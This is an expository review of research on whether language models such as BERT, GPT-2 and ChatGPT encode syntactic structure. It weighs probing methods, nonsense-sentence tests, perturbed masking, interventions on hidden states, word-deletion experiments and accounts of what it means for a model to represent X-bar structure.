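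A baseline without words can do so well partly because there are few possible trees. Five words have only 125 if links have no direction or label, and some are much more common than others. With directions and UD's labels, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell count just over a billion. An X-bar probe could have the same problem. If every node above the words has two branches, there are only 14 ways to bracket five words, or 224 if each node also marks which branch contains the head. A probe that recovers unlabelled brackets should therefore have to beat a baseline that always guesses the most common bracketing for each sentence length.

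The drop on invented words may reflect a weakness of the probes rather than a lack of syntax in the models, as Hall Maudslay and Cotterell note. They add that a fairer test would also train the probes on Jabberwocky sentences, but they had too few pseudowords to do this. The models had not learned these words either. A pseudoword may split into several unfamiliar tokens, which could make its hidden state unlike any in the probe's training data.

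Nonsense sentences made of real words avoid that problem. *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues, 2023) replaced content words in treebanks for five languages. As in the constituency experiments on RoBERTa, each replacement matched the original's part of speech, relation to its head and kinds of dependents. The method also adjusted word forms, so that "an apple" could become "a bicycle" rather than "an bicycle". Linguistic annotators judged 78% of a small English sample grammatical, compared with 36% for an earlier method that ignored dependency relations.

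The researchers trained probes on the original sentences and tested them on both the original and nonsense versions. The table shows the percentage of words that the probe attached to the right head, and how many points this score dropped on the nonsense version. The second model, mGPT, is multilingual and decoder-only.

| Language | Multilingual BERT | Loss | mGPT | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 63.1 | 7.3 | 59.5 | 12.6 |
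| English | 74.2 | 3.8 | 58.9 | 5.5 |
| French | 76.0 | 4.4 | 69.6 | 6.2 |
| German | 84.4 | 3.4 | 84.2 | 6.8 |
| Russian | 75.4 | 3.2 | 75.6 | 5.4 |

Most of these losses are much smaller than 15.4 points, although the probes and measures differ. Arps and colleagues conclude that the probes pick up syntax, and that decoder-only models lose more because their hidden states have context from only one side. But the English-only models RoBERTa and GPT-2 both lost 3.6 points, so decoder-only models don't always lose more.

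The probe can also still use information about what each word usually combines with, because each new verb has occurred with the same kinds of dependents as the verb it replaced. Kim and colleagues' results with word2vec showed how well a probe can perform with that information and no context. If performance drops only slightly on these sentences, the probe isn't relying on plausible combinations of words, but it may still be relying on the kinds of dependents each word usually takes.

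### When the probe relies on nearness

About half of all links in English dependency trees join neighbouring words, so a probe can find many of them by preferring words that are close together. Diego-Simón and colleagues tested the structural probe and the Polar Probe on 80,000 artificial sentences in which they could vary the distance between words separately from the depth of the tree. The sentences had up to three layers of embedding:

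| Type | Example with two embeddings |
|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases | The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves |
| Centre embedding | The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves |
| Right branching | The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves |

Probe accuracy fell with the distance between subject and verb even in simple sentences with no second noun, such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves". A distance of three words lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points. Accuracy also fell with depth in right-branching sentences, where each subject is next to its verb. But in centre-embedded sentences, the probes were best at recovering the innermost subject and verb, which are the deepest in the tree but also the closest together, so distance mattered more than depth.

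In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", where a single prepositional phrase separates the subject from the verb, the Polar Probe produced more wrong trees than correct ones. It tended to link "moves" to both "mouse" and "cat", which rules out the link between the nouns because a tree cannot contain a loop. The probe did better when only the true subject agreed with the verb, as in "The mouse by the cats moves", which suggests that it uses grammatical number as well as nearness. The problem was less severe with BERT-large than with the decoder-only models.

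The false link to "cat" does not mean that the model represents the cat as moving. In *Derivational Probing*, BERT-large almost always preferred the right verb form despite a misleading noun between the subject and the verb. A preference for nearby words can thus make the probe add a link that isn't there and miss one that the model may well represent.

This bias is an especially serious problem when testing for X-bar structure, because it would produce the result the theory predicts. In "student of physics with long hair", the complement "of physics" is closer to "student" than the adjunct "with long hair" is, both in the tree and in the string, so a probe that measured only distance in the string would still put them in the predicted order. Comparing "student of physics" with "student from Paris" avoids this problem, since both phrases put the preposition directly after the noun.

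### Which relations probes recover

An average over all links hides large differences between relations. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, by Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, scored a structural probe separately on 42 relations in newspaper text. The middle column of the table gives the distance within which 90% of a relation's links fall, where 1 means the words are adjacent. The last column shows roughly how well the probe recovered the relation from BERT-base.

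| Relation | Distance covering 90% of links | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed expressions, such as "up to" | 1 | Among the best |
| Passive auxiliaries, such as "was" in "was sold" | 2 | Among the best |
| Adjectives before or after a noun | 2 | Fairly high |
| Relative clauses | 9 | Fairly low |
| Coordinated words | 13 | Fairly low |
| Adverbial clauses, such as "because I forgot" | 17 | Among the worst |

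Frequency does not explain the ranking. Adverbial clauses are about as common as passive auxiliaries, but the probe recovered them far less often.

Objects did better than subjects, but distance alone could produce some of the difference, since 90% of objects are within four words of the verb, compared with seven words for subjects. The difference therefore isn't clear evidence that models treat complements differently from specifiers.

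Distance is not the only factor. The study also measured how varied the heads of each relation are, with a form of entropy that treats similar words as partly the same. If a relation has two equally frequent heads with unrelated meanings, its entropy is 1 bit. If the two heads have identical word vectors, it is 0, and if their similarity is 0.5, it is about 0.42. The full formula is

```
H  =  − Σₓ p(x) log₂ ( Σᵧ Z(x, y) p(y) )
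```

where p(x) is the share of the relation's links that have x as their head, and Z(x, y) is the similarity of two heads, from 0 to 1.

A regression on head entropy, the average logarithm of the distance and the spread of those logarithms explained 74% of the variation in score between relations. With the other two factors held constant, each extra bit of head entropy lowered the expected score by about 8 percentage points, and doubling the distance lowered it by about 17. The variety of the dependents had no similarly clear effect. Four other models, including the six-billion-parameter decoder-only GPT-J, gave similar results, but for a version of RoBERTa trained on sentences with shuffled words, the probe recovered at most 9% of links and the three factors explained only 20% of the variation.

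*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* interprets the effect of varied heads as a limit on how abstractly language models represent syntax. If a model had one abstract relation "object of", it should not matter whether the verbs are alike. This interpretation is plausible, but the limit could also be in the probe, which has to fit every relation and every head with the same linear map. A relation with varied heads may need more directions than the map can preserve, even if the model handles it well. The study also trained only one probe at each point in each model, so it does not show how much the scores would vary if the probes were retrained.

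Some complement clauses are an exception. In "I think he needs cookies", the link runs from "think" to "needs". Such links can be as long as those of adverbial clauses, but their recovery hardly falls with distance. One possible reason is that verbs like "think" create a strong expectation of a clause, which would make the link easier to encode over many words.

### How a probe misses structure

Linear probes can only find information that a linear map can extract. Suppose that a model used two numbers in each hidden state to distinguish complements from adjuncts, and gave them the same sign for complements and opposite signs for adjuncts:

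```
complements     ( 1,  1)     (−1, −1)
adjuncts        ( 1, −1)     (−1,  1)
```

No straight line separates the two rows, so every linear classifier would make errors. A probe that multiplied the two numbers would make none, because the product is 1 for complements and −1 for adjuncts. Diego-Simón and colleagues warn that if models encode syntax along a curved surface, a linear probe will distort it. A more powerful probe could find such structure, but Hewitt and Liang found that the network capable of learning combinations like this product also memorised random labels. Reducing the risk of missing structure therefore tends to increase the risk of finding structure that is absent, and vice versa.

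The information may also be spread over several words. In the constituency experiments on RoBERTa, the classifier did much better with the vectors of two words than with the vector of only one. If the level of an adjunct depends on the vectors at "student", "of" and "with" together, a probe that reads only "student" will miss it.

Even when one vector is enough, the researcher has to choose the right token and layer. In a decoder-only model, the vector at "student" can't show whether "of physics" follows. The best layer also varies between models. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, the probe did best on BERT-base right after the attention step in the eighth of twelve layers, and on GPT-J after the eighth of 28 layers. Probing both models two thirds of the way through, near the best depth for BERT-base, would have meant probing GPT-J well past its best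 layer.

A probe can also fail because its target tree is wrong. Linear probes fitted UD trees better than SUD trees in most languages, so a researcher who tried only SUD would have underestimated the models. X-bar theory offers even more choices. The target could treat either "the" or "student" as the head of "the student", and could include or omit nodes that do not branch, so a low score on one version would not rule out the others.

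Finally, the training text may contain too few examples of the structure being tested. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that their probes preferred nearby words partly because links between neighbours dominated the training data. Rare relations have little influence on a single map. The newspaper training set in the entropy study has about 800,000 links, of which only 554 lead to indirect objects, as in "gave her a book". Nouns with both a complement and an adjunct are probably also uncommon. A probe could get their levels wrong without losing much accuracy, so training would do little to correct the error. Training on artificial sentences with many such nouns would help, though the probe might then learn patterns specific to those sentences.

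A probe that failed to find X-bar trees would not show that a model lacks phrase structure. The model might encode phrases non-linearly, in the vectors of other words, or in another layer. Its phrases might also fit a different theory of syntax, or have heads but no bar levels. A failure would be stronger evidence if the same probe succeeded on data whose structure was known. Researchers could construct artificial vectors that encode X-bar distances, add as much noise as real hidden states seem to have, and check whether the probe recovers the trees from the same number of sentences. If it did, but still failed on a range of layers and tokens in a real model, that would count against the model encoding X-bar structure in the way the probe tests for.

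### Does a probe only return the theory it learned?

Even a successful probe can mislead, because its output always follows the theory behind its labels. A probe trained on X-bar trees would predict X-bar trees, just as one trained on UD trees predicts UD trees, even if the model organises sentences differently. Arps and colleagues write that their probe "does not necessarily decode the syntactic generalizations that the model has learnt".

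The circularity is only partial, because the labels determine what kind of tree a probe produces but not whether the tree is correct for a new sentence. Probes on untrained networks learn from the same labels and do much worse, so good results depend on something the model has learned. It is harder to choose between theories that agree on most of a sentence. UD, SUD and X-bar theory all link "student" to what follows it in some way, so hidden states that support one kind of tree will usually partly support the others. A high score for X-bar trees would favour X-bar theory only if it came from the places where the theories differ.

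### Trees from a model without a treebank

*Perturbed Masking* (2020) introduced a way to derive trees from BERT without training a probe. The method hides, or masks, words to measure how much one contributes to the model's representation of another:

1. Mask word i and record the hidden state at its position.
2. Mask word j as well and record the hidden state at position i again.
3. Take the distance between the two states as the impact of j on i.

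If masking "chase" greatly changes the state at the masked position of "mice", then "chase" has a high impact on "mice". The method measures this impact for every pair of words, and an algorithm then builds the dependency tree in which heads have the greatest total impact on their dependents. The method uses no treebank, so the links cannot come from a linguist's labels.

Buder-Gröndahl (2024), in *What does Parameter-free Probing Really Uncover?*, applied the method to 993 English sentences and compared the resulting BERT trees with UD trees. The two gave different heads to 58% of the words. In 35% of these cases, BERT's tree attached the word to the root of the UD tree, which is usually the main verb. A preference for nearby words does not explain this, because BERT's links were slightly longer on average than UD's (3.66 words against 3.52).

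The trees were much closer to UD in main clauses than in embedded ones. The table shows how often a word's head differed:

| | Main clause | Clause as complement | Relative clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 24% | 92% | 81% |
| Objects | 15% | 73% | 78% |

In "projects include extending the district", for example, BERT's tree makes "district" depend on "include", although "district" is the object of "extending". No mainstream theory of syntax treats the object of an embedded verb as an object of the main verb.

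BERT's trees also split up noun phrases. In "this will put new limits on", the adjective "new" depended on "put". In "there was a time", both "a" and "time" depended on "was". The analysis in which "a" heads the phrase does not explain this result either, because "time" would then depend on "a". X-bar theory requires "a time" to form a phrase, but this tree does not group the two words.

Prepositions were the main exception. In "browse at the morning market", BERT's tree attached "market" to "at", as SUD and X-bar theory do. The pattern became unreliable when the phrase modified something other than the root. Buder-Gröndahl concludes that researchers should question whether human grammar is the right analogy for BERT.

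### Are these trees the model's own grammar?

That conclusion depends on treating impact as a sign of headedness, which is doubtful. Impact measures how much one word helps BERT fill in another, and the main verb can help with words throughout the sentence because it limits their grammatical forms and likely meanings. Buder-Gröndahl suggests this as a reason for the many links to the root. If so, the trees show which words are informative, not necessarily which words BERT combines into phrases. For example, "include" could make "district" more likely without BERT treating "district" as the verb's object.

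The method also changes the sentence it measures by masking words. When "district" is masked, BERT must predict it from context, and masking "extending" too leaves even less context. BERT's hidden states may then encode the phrase differently than they would in the full sentence.

The algorithm that turns impacts into a tree has its own effect. Every word must receive exactly one head, even if two words have nearly the same impact or none has much. Niu, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Using Roark-Hollingshead Distance to Probe BERT's Syntactic Competence*, examined a version of perturbed masking that builds constituency trees by repeatedly splitting a sentence in two. They compared its trees with those of the Penn Treebank:

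| What the trees come from | F1, short sentences | F1, standard test set |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 58.0 | 42.1 |
| Always branching to the right | 56.7 | 39.8 |
| Always branching to the left | 19.6 | 9.0 |
| Random vectors in place of BERT's | 51.6 | 29.7 |
| Distances computed from the correct trees | 67.0 | 50.1 |

With random vectors, the algorithm still scored 51.6 on short sentences, so the algorithm itself produced much of the structure in its output. BERT's trees were also closer to trees that always branch to the right than to the treebank's trees.

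The last row shows the opposite error. Niu and colleagues gave the algorithm numbers that encode how high in the correct tree each pair of neighbouring words meets, and it still recovered only about half to two thirds of the structure. Some of the shortfall is probably unavoidable, because the algorithm gives every node two branches and treebank nodes often have more. A low score from this method is therefore poor evidence that structure is missing. The results concern constituency trees, though, and Buder-Gröndahl's dependency trees came from a different algorithm. A chain that links each word to its neighbour does not reproduce those trees, and many of their odd links run back to the main verb.

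Perturbed masking thus replaces the assumptions in a treebank with assumptions about how to measure impact and build trees. Its results are still a useful warning that BERT's hidden states contain strong relations between words that no standard tree includes. They do not show that syntactic relations are absent, since a supervised probe can recover many of them from the same model. The evidence also comes from only one version of BERT and a small collection of English sentences. Decoder-only models would need a different method because they do not learn to fill in masked words.

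### Which languages, models and phenomena have researchers studied?

How often probes make these errors may vary between languages and models, but research has covered only a small share of them. Graichen and colleagues reviewed articles containing 1,015 results from work up to July 2025. Of these articles, 91% tested English and 69% tested only English. BERT accounts for 30% of the model results, and BERT and its variants together account for 58%.

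The dominance of English makes some errors hard to detect. A probe that has learned to choose the word on the left will often choose the head in English, but would usually choose the wrong word in Japanese.

Most articles studied phenomena that are easy to test with existing tools, such as parts of speech, agreement, word order and the trees in treebanks. Far fewer studied phenomena that connect syntax with meaning, such as which noun a pronoun refers to, or how "what" relates to a distant verb. About 62% studied only one type of phenomenon.

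Results on easier topics, such as agreement, may also give too favourable an impression. When models had to prefer the grammatical sentence of a pair, the median score was above 85% for each kind of agreement, but below 75% for argument structure, the difference between raising and control verbs, and limits on where question words can come from. These three topics are closer than agreement to X-bar theory's claims about complements and clauses. However, the scores measure the models' choices between sentences, so a low score does not show what the hidden states contain.

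Probing has become less common. In their review, Graichen and colleagues found 24 probing studies of bidirectional models from 2022 but only 9 from 2023, and they suspect that published criticism of the method contributed to the decline. They found almost no studies of decoder-only models that relied on probing alone. Chen and Chin's work on such models came after the period the review covers.

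## Do models use the structure that probes find, and is that what it takes to represent it?

A hidden state can contain information that the rest of the network doesn't use. If a probe finds a link between "guests" and "donate", the model may or may not rely on that link to predict the verb form. *Schrödinger's Tree* (2021) therefore distinguishes properties that merely occur in a model's hidden states from properties that the model uses in its original task.

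### Probe scores and grammatical choices

If models use the trees that probes recover, one might expect models with more accurate trees to make better grammatical choices. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* on 32 open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters. They measured grammatical choices with BLiMP, which has 1,000 pairs of English sentences for each of 67 grammatical contrasts. In one pair, "The guests who conceal every waiter donate" is grammatical and the same sentence with "donates" is not. A model gets the pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

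The researchers trained three linear probes on Universal Dependencies (UD) parses of newspaper text. One was Hewitt and Manning's structural probe. The orthogonal probe is a variant that rotates the hidden states and then rescales each dimension, which makes it less prone to memorising training trees. The head word probe picks out the head of each word, so it also recovers the direction of links. For each probe, they fitted a line that predicts a model's BLiMP accuracy from its probe score, with one data point per model:

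| Probe | Slope | p-value | Variation explained (adjusted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 4.9% |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.157 | 3.5% |
| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | None |

None of the slopes differs significantly from zero. Based on the first slope, a model whose trees are ten points better would score only 1.3 points higher on BLiMP.

BLiMP groups its contrasts into 13 phenomena. The structural and orthogonal probes' scores significantly predicted accuracy on only one of them, anaphor agreement ("The girl hurt herself", not "himself"), and the head word probe's scores on none. Agarwal and colleagues doubt even this exception because of a control probe, which predicts how similar two words of the same part of speech are according to GloVe, a set of word vectors that ignore context. This task requires no sentence structure, yet the control probe's scores significantly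 predicted accuracy on irregular word forms. One isolated correlation is therefore weak evidence that syntax is responsible.

A relationship that holds for the links that matter might not show up in scores for whole trees, so Agarwal and colleagues took four difficult contrasts and checked only the critical link in each, such as the one between "guests" and "donate". In three of the contrasts, for most models, the probe's success or failure on the link matched the model's on the pair only 40 to 60% of the time. Unrelated outcomes would match about as often. For example, if the probe found the link in 60% of sentences and the model got 60% of the pairs right, they would match by chance in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases.

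They also compared sentences within each model. Only 8 of the 67 contrasts had at least five models with significantly better trees for the pairs they got right than for the pairs they got wrong.

### What the missing correlation leaves open

A regression with one point per model compares models with each other, but whether a model uses a structure depends on how the states inside that model are related. If two models both rely on syntactic links and one encodes some of them non-linearly, that model will have a lower probe score, although its grammatical choices may be just as good. A strong correlation would not have established use either, since better training could improve both the trees and the choices of models that never use the trees. The regression also had little variation to explain, because the models' average accuracies ranged only from about 78 to 86%.

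The comparisons within single models come closer to the question, but the probe uses a vector that isn't available when the model predicts the verb. A decoder-only model predicts "donate" or "donates" from its hidden state at "waiter". The probe looks for the critical link in the vectors at "guests" and "donate", and the model computes the second of these only after the prediction. Bidirectional models have a similar problem. The researchers score them by masking each word in turn, so the model predicts "donate" from a different vector at that position than the one the probe reads. A better test would check whether the state at "waiter" marks "guests" as a noun that still lacks its verb.

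Agarwal and colleagues write that their negative finding "preempts" the question of whether models use what probes find. That claim is too strong, for the reasons above. Their result does show that a high attachment score does not reliably indicate which models have good grammar, and a high score from an X-bar probe might be no better.

### Editing parse states in GPT-2

An older experiment tested use more directly, by changing hidden states and observing the model's predictions. Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, trained probes to imitate a parser that works from left to right. The parser keeps a stack of words that may still need links:

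```
words so far     stack         next action
the dog          the, dog      make "the" a dependent of "dog"
the dog          dog           take the next word
the dog bit      dog, bit      make "dog" a dependent of "bit"
```

The parse state consists of the stack and the links made so far. This partial tree suits a decoder-only model better than a finished tree does.

The test sentences begin with words such as "Even though the band left the party". "The party" can be the object of "left", as in "Even though the band left the party I stayed", or the subject of a new clause, as in "Even though the band left the party went on". "Party" is a complement of "left" only in the first reading. GPT-2's hidden states favour that reading until "went" arrives. The model cannot change its earlier vectors at that point, but by the structural probe's distances the new vector at "went" is closer to "party"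 than "left" is, so the minimum spanning tree loses the link between "left" and "party". A decoder-only model can therefore revise a tree without changing any earlier hidden state.

To edit a parse state, the researchers calculated which small change to GPT-2's hidden states would most increase the probe's probability for a chosen parsing action. They repeated this in small steps and then let the model continue from the edited states. Editing towards either reading made the matching continuation more likely, and the effect was significant at several layers. It was largest at layer 2 of the small GPT-2, where continuations such as "went on" became about eight times as likely on average. (The paper equates this with 3 nats, but 3 nats would be a twentyfold increase, while eightfold is 3 bits.)

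Eisape and colleagues concede that the effects are small in absolute terms. The control continuations, which fit both readings or neither, also did not respond as expected. The edits worked only with a probe that feeds the top two words of the stack into a small neural network. Edits based on the geometric probe, which uses distances and depths like Hewitt and Manning's, did not change the predictions as expected. GPT-2 may therefore use syntax in some form other than a tree-like geometry.

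The experiment is still some evidence that GPT-2 uses information about whether a verb has a complement. But the edit may have changed a property of the verb instead of a tree. "Performed" cannot take "the party" as its object, and GPT-2 assigned "went on" a higher probability after "performed" than after "left". An edit that made the representation of "left" more like that of "performed" would have the same effect. The experiment also doesn't show whether GPT-2 represents bar levels, since a dependency tree distinguishes the two readings too.

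### Other interventions

Researchers can also erase information from a model and see what it loses. *Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of the Processing of Syntactic Constraints* does this with supertags, the detailed word categories of combinatory categorial grammar. The supertag of "chase" in "cats chase mice" specifies that the verb combines first with a noun phrase on its right and then with one on its left, just as X-bar theory attaches the complement before the specifier. Erasing the information useful for predicting supertags sharply reduced the models' ability to predict words, both in models trained on supertags and in models trained only to predict words.

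That is evidence that the model uses the erased information, but not specifically that it uses the order of attachment. A supertag also contains the word's part of speech, and a model that could no longer distinguish nouns from verbs would predict words badly for that reason alone. As a control, researchers could erase only parts of speech and compare the damage.

*The Structural Sources of Verb Meanings Revisited* intervenes differently, by removing information while models learn. Removing syntactic information damaged the models' representations of verbs more than removing information about which words occur together. Language models therefore use syntax to learn what verbs mean, but this does not show that a trained model uses a tree when it processes a sentence.

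Recent interventions on hidden states give some evidence that models use the structure probes find. McCoy and colleagues' edits to word positions changed the model's behaviour. Steering "with" phrases in Gemma-2 also changed behaviour, though possibly not by changing what the phrases attach to. Chen and Chin measured how their patches affected word distances, but not whether the patches changed the model's predictions. Agarwal and colleagues cite work from 2021 in which erasing what a probe had found changed behaviour predictably, but not robustly across models or probes.

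Some behavioural evidence suggests that models do not use this structure. Koo and Kim also tested sentences in which a question word comes before the clause that explains it, as in "I don't know which student, but the teacher praised a student". People fill in the missing clause as they read. The three language models either showed no sensitivity to it or showed the opposite effect. Even if their hidden states encode the missing clause, the models do not use it in these predictions as people do.

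### Deleting words after one example

Liu, Xiang and Ding (2024), in *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation in both Humans and Large Language Models*, looked for signs that people and language models use phrases to solve a puzzle. They are told that a man named John speaks oddly, saying "she had" instead of "She had an idea", and have to guess what he would say instead of "We put some orders together".

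One example is compatible with many rules. John might, for instance, drop the last two words and say "We put some", or drop a noun phrase and say "We put together". The instructions don't mention phrases or deletion. The shortened sentences are usually ungrammatical, so a model cannot solve the puzzle just by producing likely text.

In the main experiment, 30 native speakers of English and 30 of Chinese each solved 24 puzzles, and ChatGPT, in a version from March 2023, solved 7,200 in each language. Both groups deleted whole constituents more often than random deletion would. *Peer Review File* (2025), which contains the exchange between the journal's reviewers and the researchers, gives ChatGPT's rates:

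| | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| One example | 62% | 47% |
| Several examples (up to five) | 78% | 52% |

In many of the remaining answers, ChatGPT did something other than delete one string of words. In a further experiment, where the words deleted in the example could be any kind of constituent, GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1 and Llama 3 gave broadly similar results.

On simple sentences with the same structure in Chinese and English, the gap between people and ChatGPT was much larger in Chinese. Chinese speakers deleted constituents in 97% of the Chinese puzzles and 93% of the English ones, while ChatGPT did so in 43% and 87%.

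The choice of constituent also shows which rule the participants inferred. Suppose the example deletes "an idea" from "She had an idea" and the new sentence is "We planned for the future". A participant who inferred that the rule is to delete a noun phrase will delete "the future", while one who inferred that it is to delete whatever sits directly inside the verb phrase will delete "for the future". People and ChatGPT both preferred the larger deletion in English and the smaller one in Chinese.

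The English preference resembles X-bar theory's idea of a complement, which can be a noun phrase in one sentence and a prepositional phrase in another. But the treebank trees behind the experiment place complements and adjuncts side by side in the verb phrase, so both fit the rule. A researcher could distinguish complements from adjuncts by using an example that deletes an object, then testing "She waited for a bus" and "She waited for a week". A participant who had inferred "delete the complement" would delete only "for a bus".

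### From deletions to a tree

Different examples lead participants to delete different parts of the same sentence. Liu and colleagues used this to rebuild whole trees. They illustrate the method with "John found the cat" and 1,000 hypothetical answers, of which 530 delete "the cat", 440 delete "found the cat" and 30 delete "John found". A tree explains an answer if the deleted words form one of its constituents:

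```
[John [found [the cat]]]      530 + 440  =  970 of 1,000  =  97%
[[John found] [the cat]]      530 +  30  =  560 of 1,000  =  56%
```

An algorithm searches all trees with two branches at every node and selects the one that explains the most answers. Liu and colleagues did this for 60 sentences per language with ChatGPT and 12 with people. The selected trees explained about 80% of the deletions in both groups. They also matched the treebank's trees better than trees rebuilt from random deletions did.

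Such an algorithm returns a tree whatever the answers are, so the comparison with random deletions is essential. The trees also lack heads and categories, but they could contain intermediate units that the treebank leaves out. If a participant deleted "student of physics" and left "the" behind, the deletion would not count toward the rate of constituent deletion, because the treebank groups "the" with "student". A rebuilt tree could still include "student of physics" as a unit. An experiment could encourage such answers by showing an example like "She met the king of France" shortened to "She met the", and then check whether the participant deletes "student of physics" or only "student".

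### Phrases or familiar word sequences?

A participant could also delete groups of words that often occur together, without any tree. Liberman (2025), in *Latent trees*, argues that constituents are implicit in the statistics of word sequences and that algorithms have taken advantage of this for decades. His examples use counts of neighbouring words in a collection of medical texts:

| Phrase | First pair | Second pair | Grouping |
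|---|---|---|---|
| sickle cell anemia | 10,561 | 2,422 | [[sickle cell] anemia] |
| rat bile duct | 203 | 22,366 | [rat [bile duct]] |

In both cases, the more frequent pair is the constituent. A reader commenting on *LLMs and tree-structuring* (2025), a blog post about the study, raises the related objection that picking the most cohesive chunk of words could solve the task, and that recognising one chunk is not the same as representing a sentence as a nested tree.

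Common verb-preposition combinations influence which words people and ChatGPT delete. The supplement to *Active use of latent tree-structured sentence representation in humans and large language models* (2025) compares sentences that share one structure but differ in how strongly the verb and preposition go together. When the pair was common, such as "look at", both people and ChatGPT more often kept it and deleted only the noun phrase after it. The correlation was 0.44 for people and 0.56 for ChatGPT. A fixed syntactic rule would not produce this variation.

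The frequency of particular words is not the whole explanation, though. ChatGPT still deleted constituents more often than chance in nonsense sentences such as "The obvious summer lies on the retrieval", whose content words rarely occur together. But it did so less often than in ordinary sentences, which one reviewer took as a sign that lexical cues and syntax are intertwined, and it failed to give a usable answer much more often. The nonsense sentences also keep the same sequence of word categories, so a model that had learned that a determiner, adjective and noun usually form a chunk could delete "the obvious summer" without representing the sentence as a whole.

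A language model can learn phrases from statistics and still represent them, since it has little else to learn them from. It may have learned a structure that applies throughout the sentence, or only separate preferences for certain chunks. The rebuilt trees are only limited evidence for structure, because they combine answers from many puzzles, each of which requires a single constituent.

The same reviewer questioned whether a language puzzle shows how anyone normally uses language. Liu and colleagues replied that by "active use" they mean that a representation influences behaviour, here in solving a puzzle. This claim is fair but narrow. The experiment also does not connect the deletions to any hidden state. With an open model such as Llama 3, a researcher could edit the state that a probe decodes as "party is the object of left" and check whether the model then deletes different words.

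### Drawing a tree on request

Language models can also analyse sentences explicitly. According to Pohl, writing for UC Berkeley, the linguist Gašper Beguš and his team asked Llama 3.1 and several versions of ChatGPT for syntactic trees of 120 complex sentences. One sentence was "Eliza wanted her cast out", which can mean that Eliza wanted someone expelled or wanted a plaster cast removed.

Drawing an X-bar tree requires knowledge about linguistics, which textbooks in the training data can supply. A student can speak grammatically before learning to draw these trees in a course. A model might likewise use phrase structure but draw poor trees because it had rarely encountered the notation. It could also draw the trees without using them to process sentences.

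In the word-deletion study, researchers also asked ChatGPT to parse the test sentences. The trees it drew agreed with the treebank about as well as the trees rebuilt from its deletions did, but they explained significantly fewer of the deletions. How well ChatGPT parsed a sentence also did not reliably predict how good a tree its deletions produced. The correlation was below 0.43 in every condition, and weaker after the researchers accounted for how hard each sentence was to parse. So ChatGPT did not choose its deletions simply by drawing a tree and removing a branch. Its drawn trees are poor evidence about the groupings behind its deletions, and worse evidence about its hidden states.

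### What "represents X-bar structure" could mean

Even if we knew everything a model uses, it could still be unclear what it means to say that the model represents linguistic structure. Read literally, the title of Manning and colleagues' 2020 paper, *Emergent linguistic structure in artificial neural networks trained by self-supervision*, places the structure in the network itself and not just in a linguist's description of it. In *Linguistic representations in large language models*, Buder-Gröndahl objects that researchers regularly endorse such claims although it is unclear how to interpret them.

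The claim that a model represents the N' "student of physics" could mean at least three things:

- Someone can decode the N' from the hidden states.
- Some state stands in for the N' in the model's own processing.
- The model's behaviour matches that of a system that groups words in this way, whatever happens inside it.

These readings require different evidence, and a model could satisfy one without the others.

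### Decodable information

*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) states a strong form of the assumption behind probing: a model represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict it from the model's hidden states. This criterion is easy to test but too easy to meet.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* shows that contextual vectors such as BERT's contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does, under the mild assumption that the sentence can be reconstructed from the vectors. A network computes these vectors from the sentence alone, so it cannot add information about which word is the head, and if the sentence can be reconstructed, no information is lost. If representing a head only required containing information about it, the printed words "the student of physics" would represent their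 own head as well as BERT does.

A defender of decodability as the standard for representation can require that the information be easy to extract, for instance with a linear map. Syntactic heads then meet the standard fairly well, since the Polar Probe recovered most links in BERT-large along with their direction. But the standard now depends on the choice of probe, and it remains weak for bar levels. Whether a model "represents" bar levels would depend on whether the researcher considers Covington's procedure for building X-bar trees from dependency links simple enough to be part of the probe.

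### A state that stands in for structure

On a stricter reading, a structure counts as a representation only if it is used. A subway map represents a network because its lines correspond to real connections and passengers rely on that correspondence when they choose a route. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) examines what this account would require of language models whose only input is text.

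The structural probe tests for exactly this kind of correspondence and finds a fair approximation of it. It is much less certain whether any part of the network relies on it, because the edits to GPT-2 worked with the neural network probe but not with the geometric one.

Jacqueline Harding proposed criteria in 2023 that turn this reading into experiments. They require, roughly, that a state carry information about a property, that the model use the information in a task, and that the state be able to misrepresent the property. The criteria apply to heads and bar levels as follows:

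| Criterion | Heads | Bar levels |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Probes recover most dependency links | No probe has isolated them |
| Use | Edited parse states shift GPT-2's predictions slightly | None of the interventions above tests it |
| Misrepresentation | A possible case in "left the party went on" | None of the experiments above tests it |

In the last example, GPT-2's hidden states before "went" make "party" a dependent of "left", which turns out to be wrong. GPT-2 also finds "went on" more surprising after "left" than after "performed". One would expect both the wrong state and the matching prediction error if GPT-2 were misrepresenting the structure. But "party" is a plausible object of "left" at that point, so one could also describe the state as a correct estimate of what is likely.

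*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding's account ties representation to a particular task, which makes its claims less general. A state that represents complements in word prediction might not count as representing them in the deletion puzzle, even if the model uses the same state for both. The paper also rejects Harding's use of misrepresentation as a criterion. A mostly inaccurate representation can still be enough for success in a task, so accuracy alone does not explain why a model succeeds or fails.

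The first objection matters for X-bar theory because the theory describes a structure that speakers are supposed to use whenever they understand or produce a phrase, and evidence from one task would support only part of that claim. Dropping the last criterion would change little here, because evidence that bar levels meet the other two is already lacking.

### A description of what the model computes

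The third reading follows the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes and how it does so. On this reading, an X-bar grammar could describe which strings a model accepts and which words it treats as a unit without describing the model's internal states, much as arithmetic describes what a pocket calculator computes but not its circuits.

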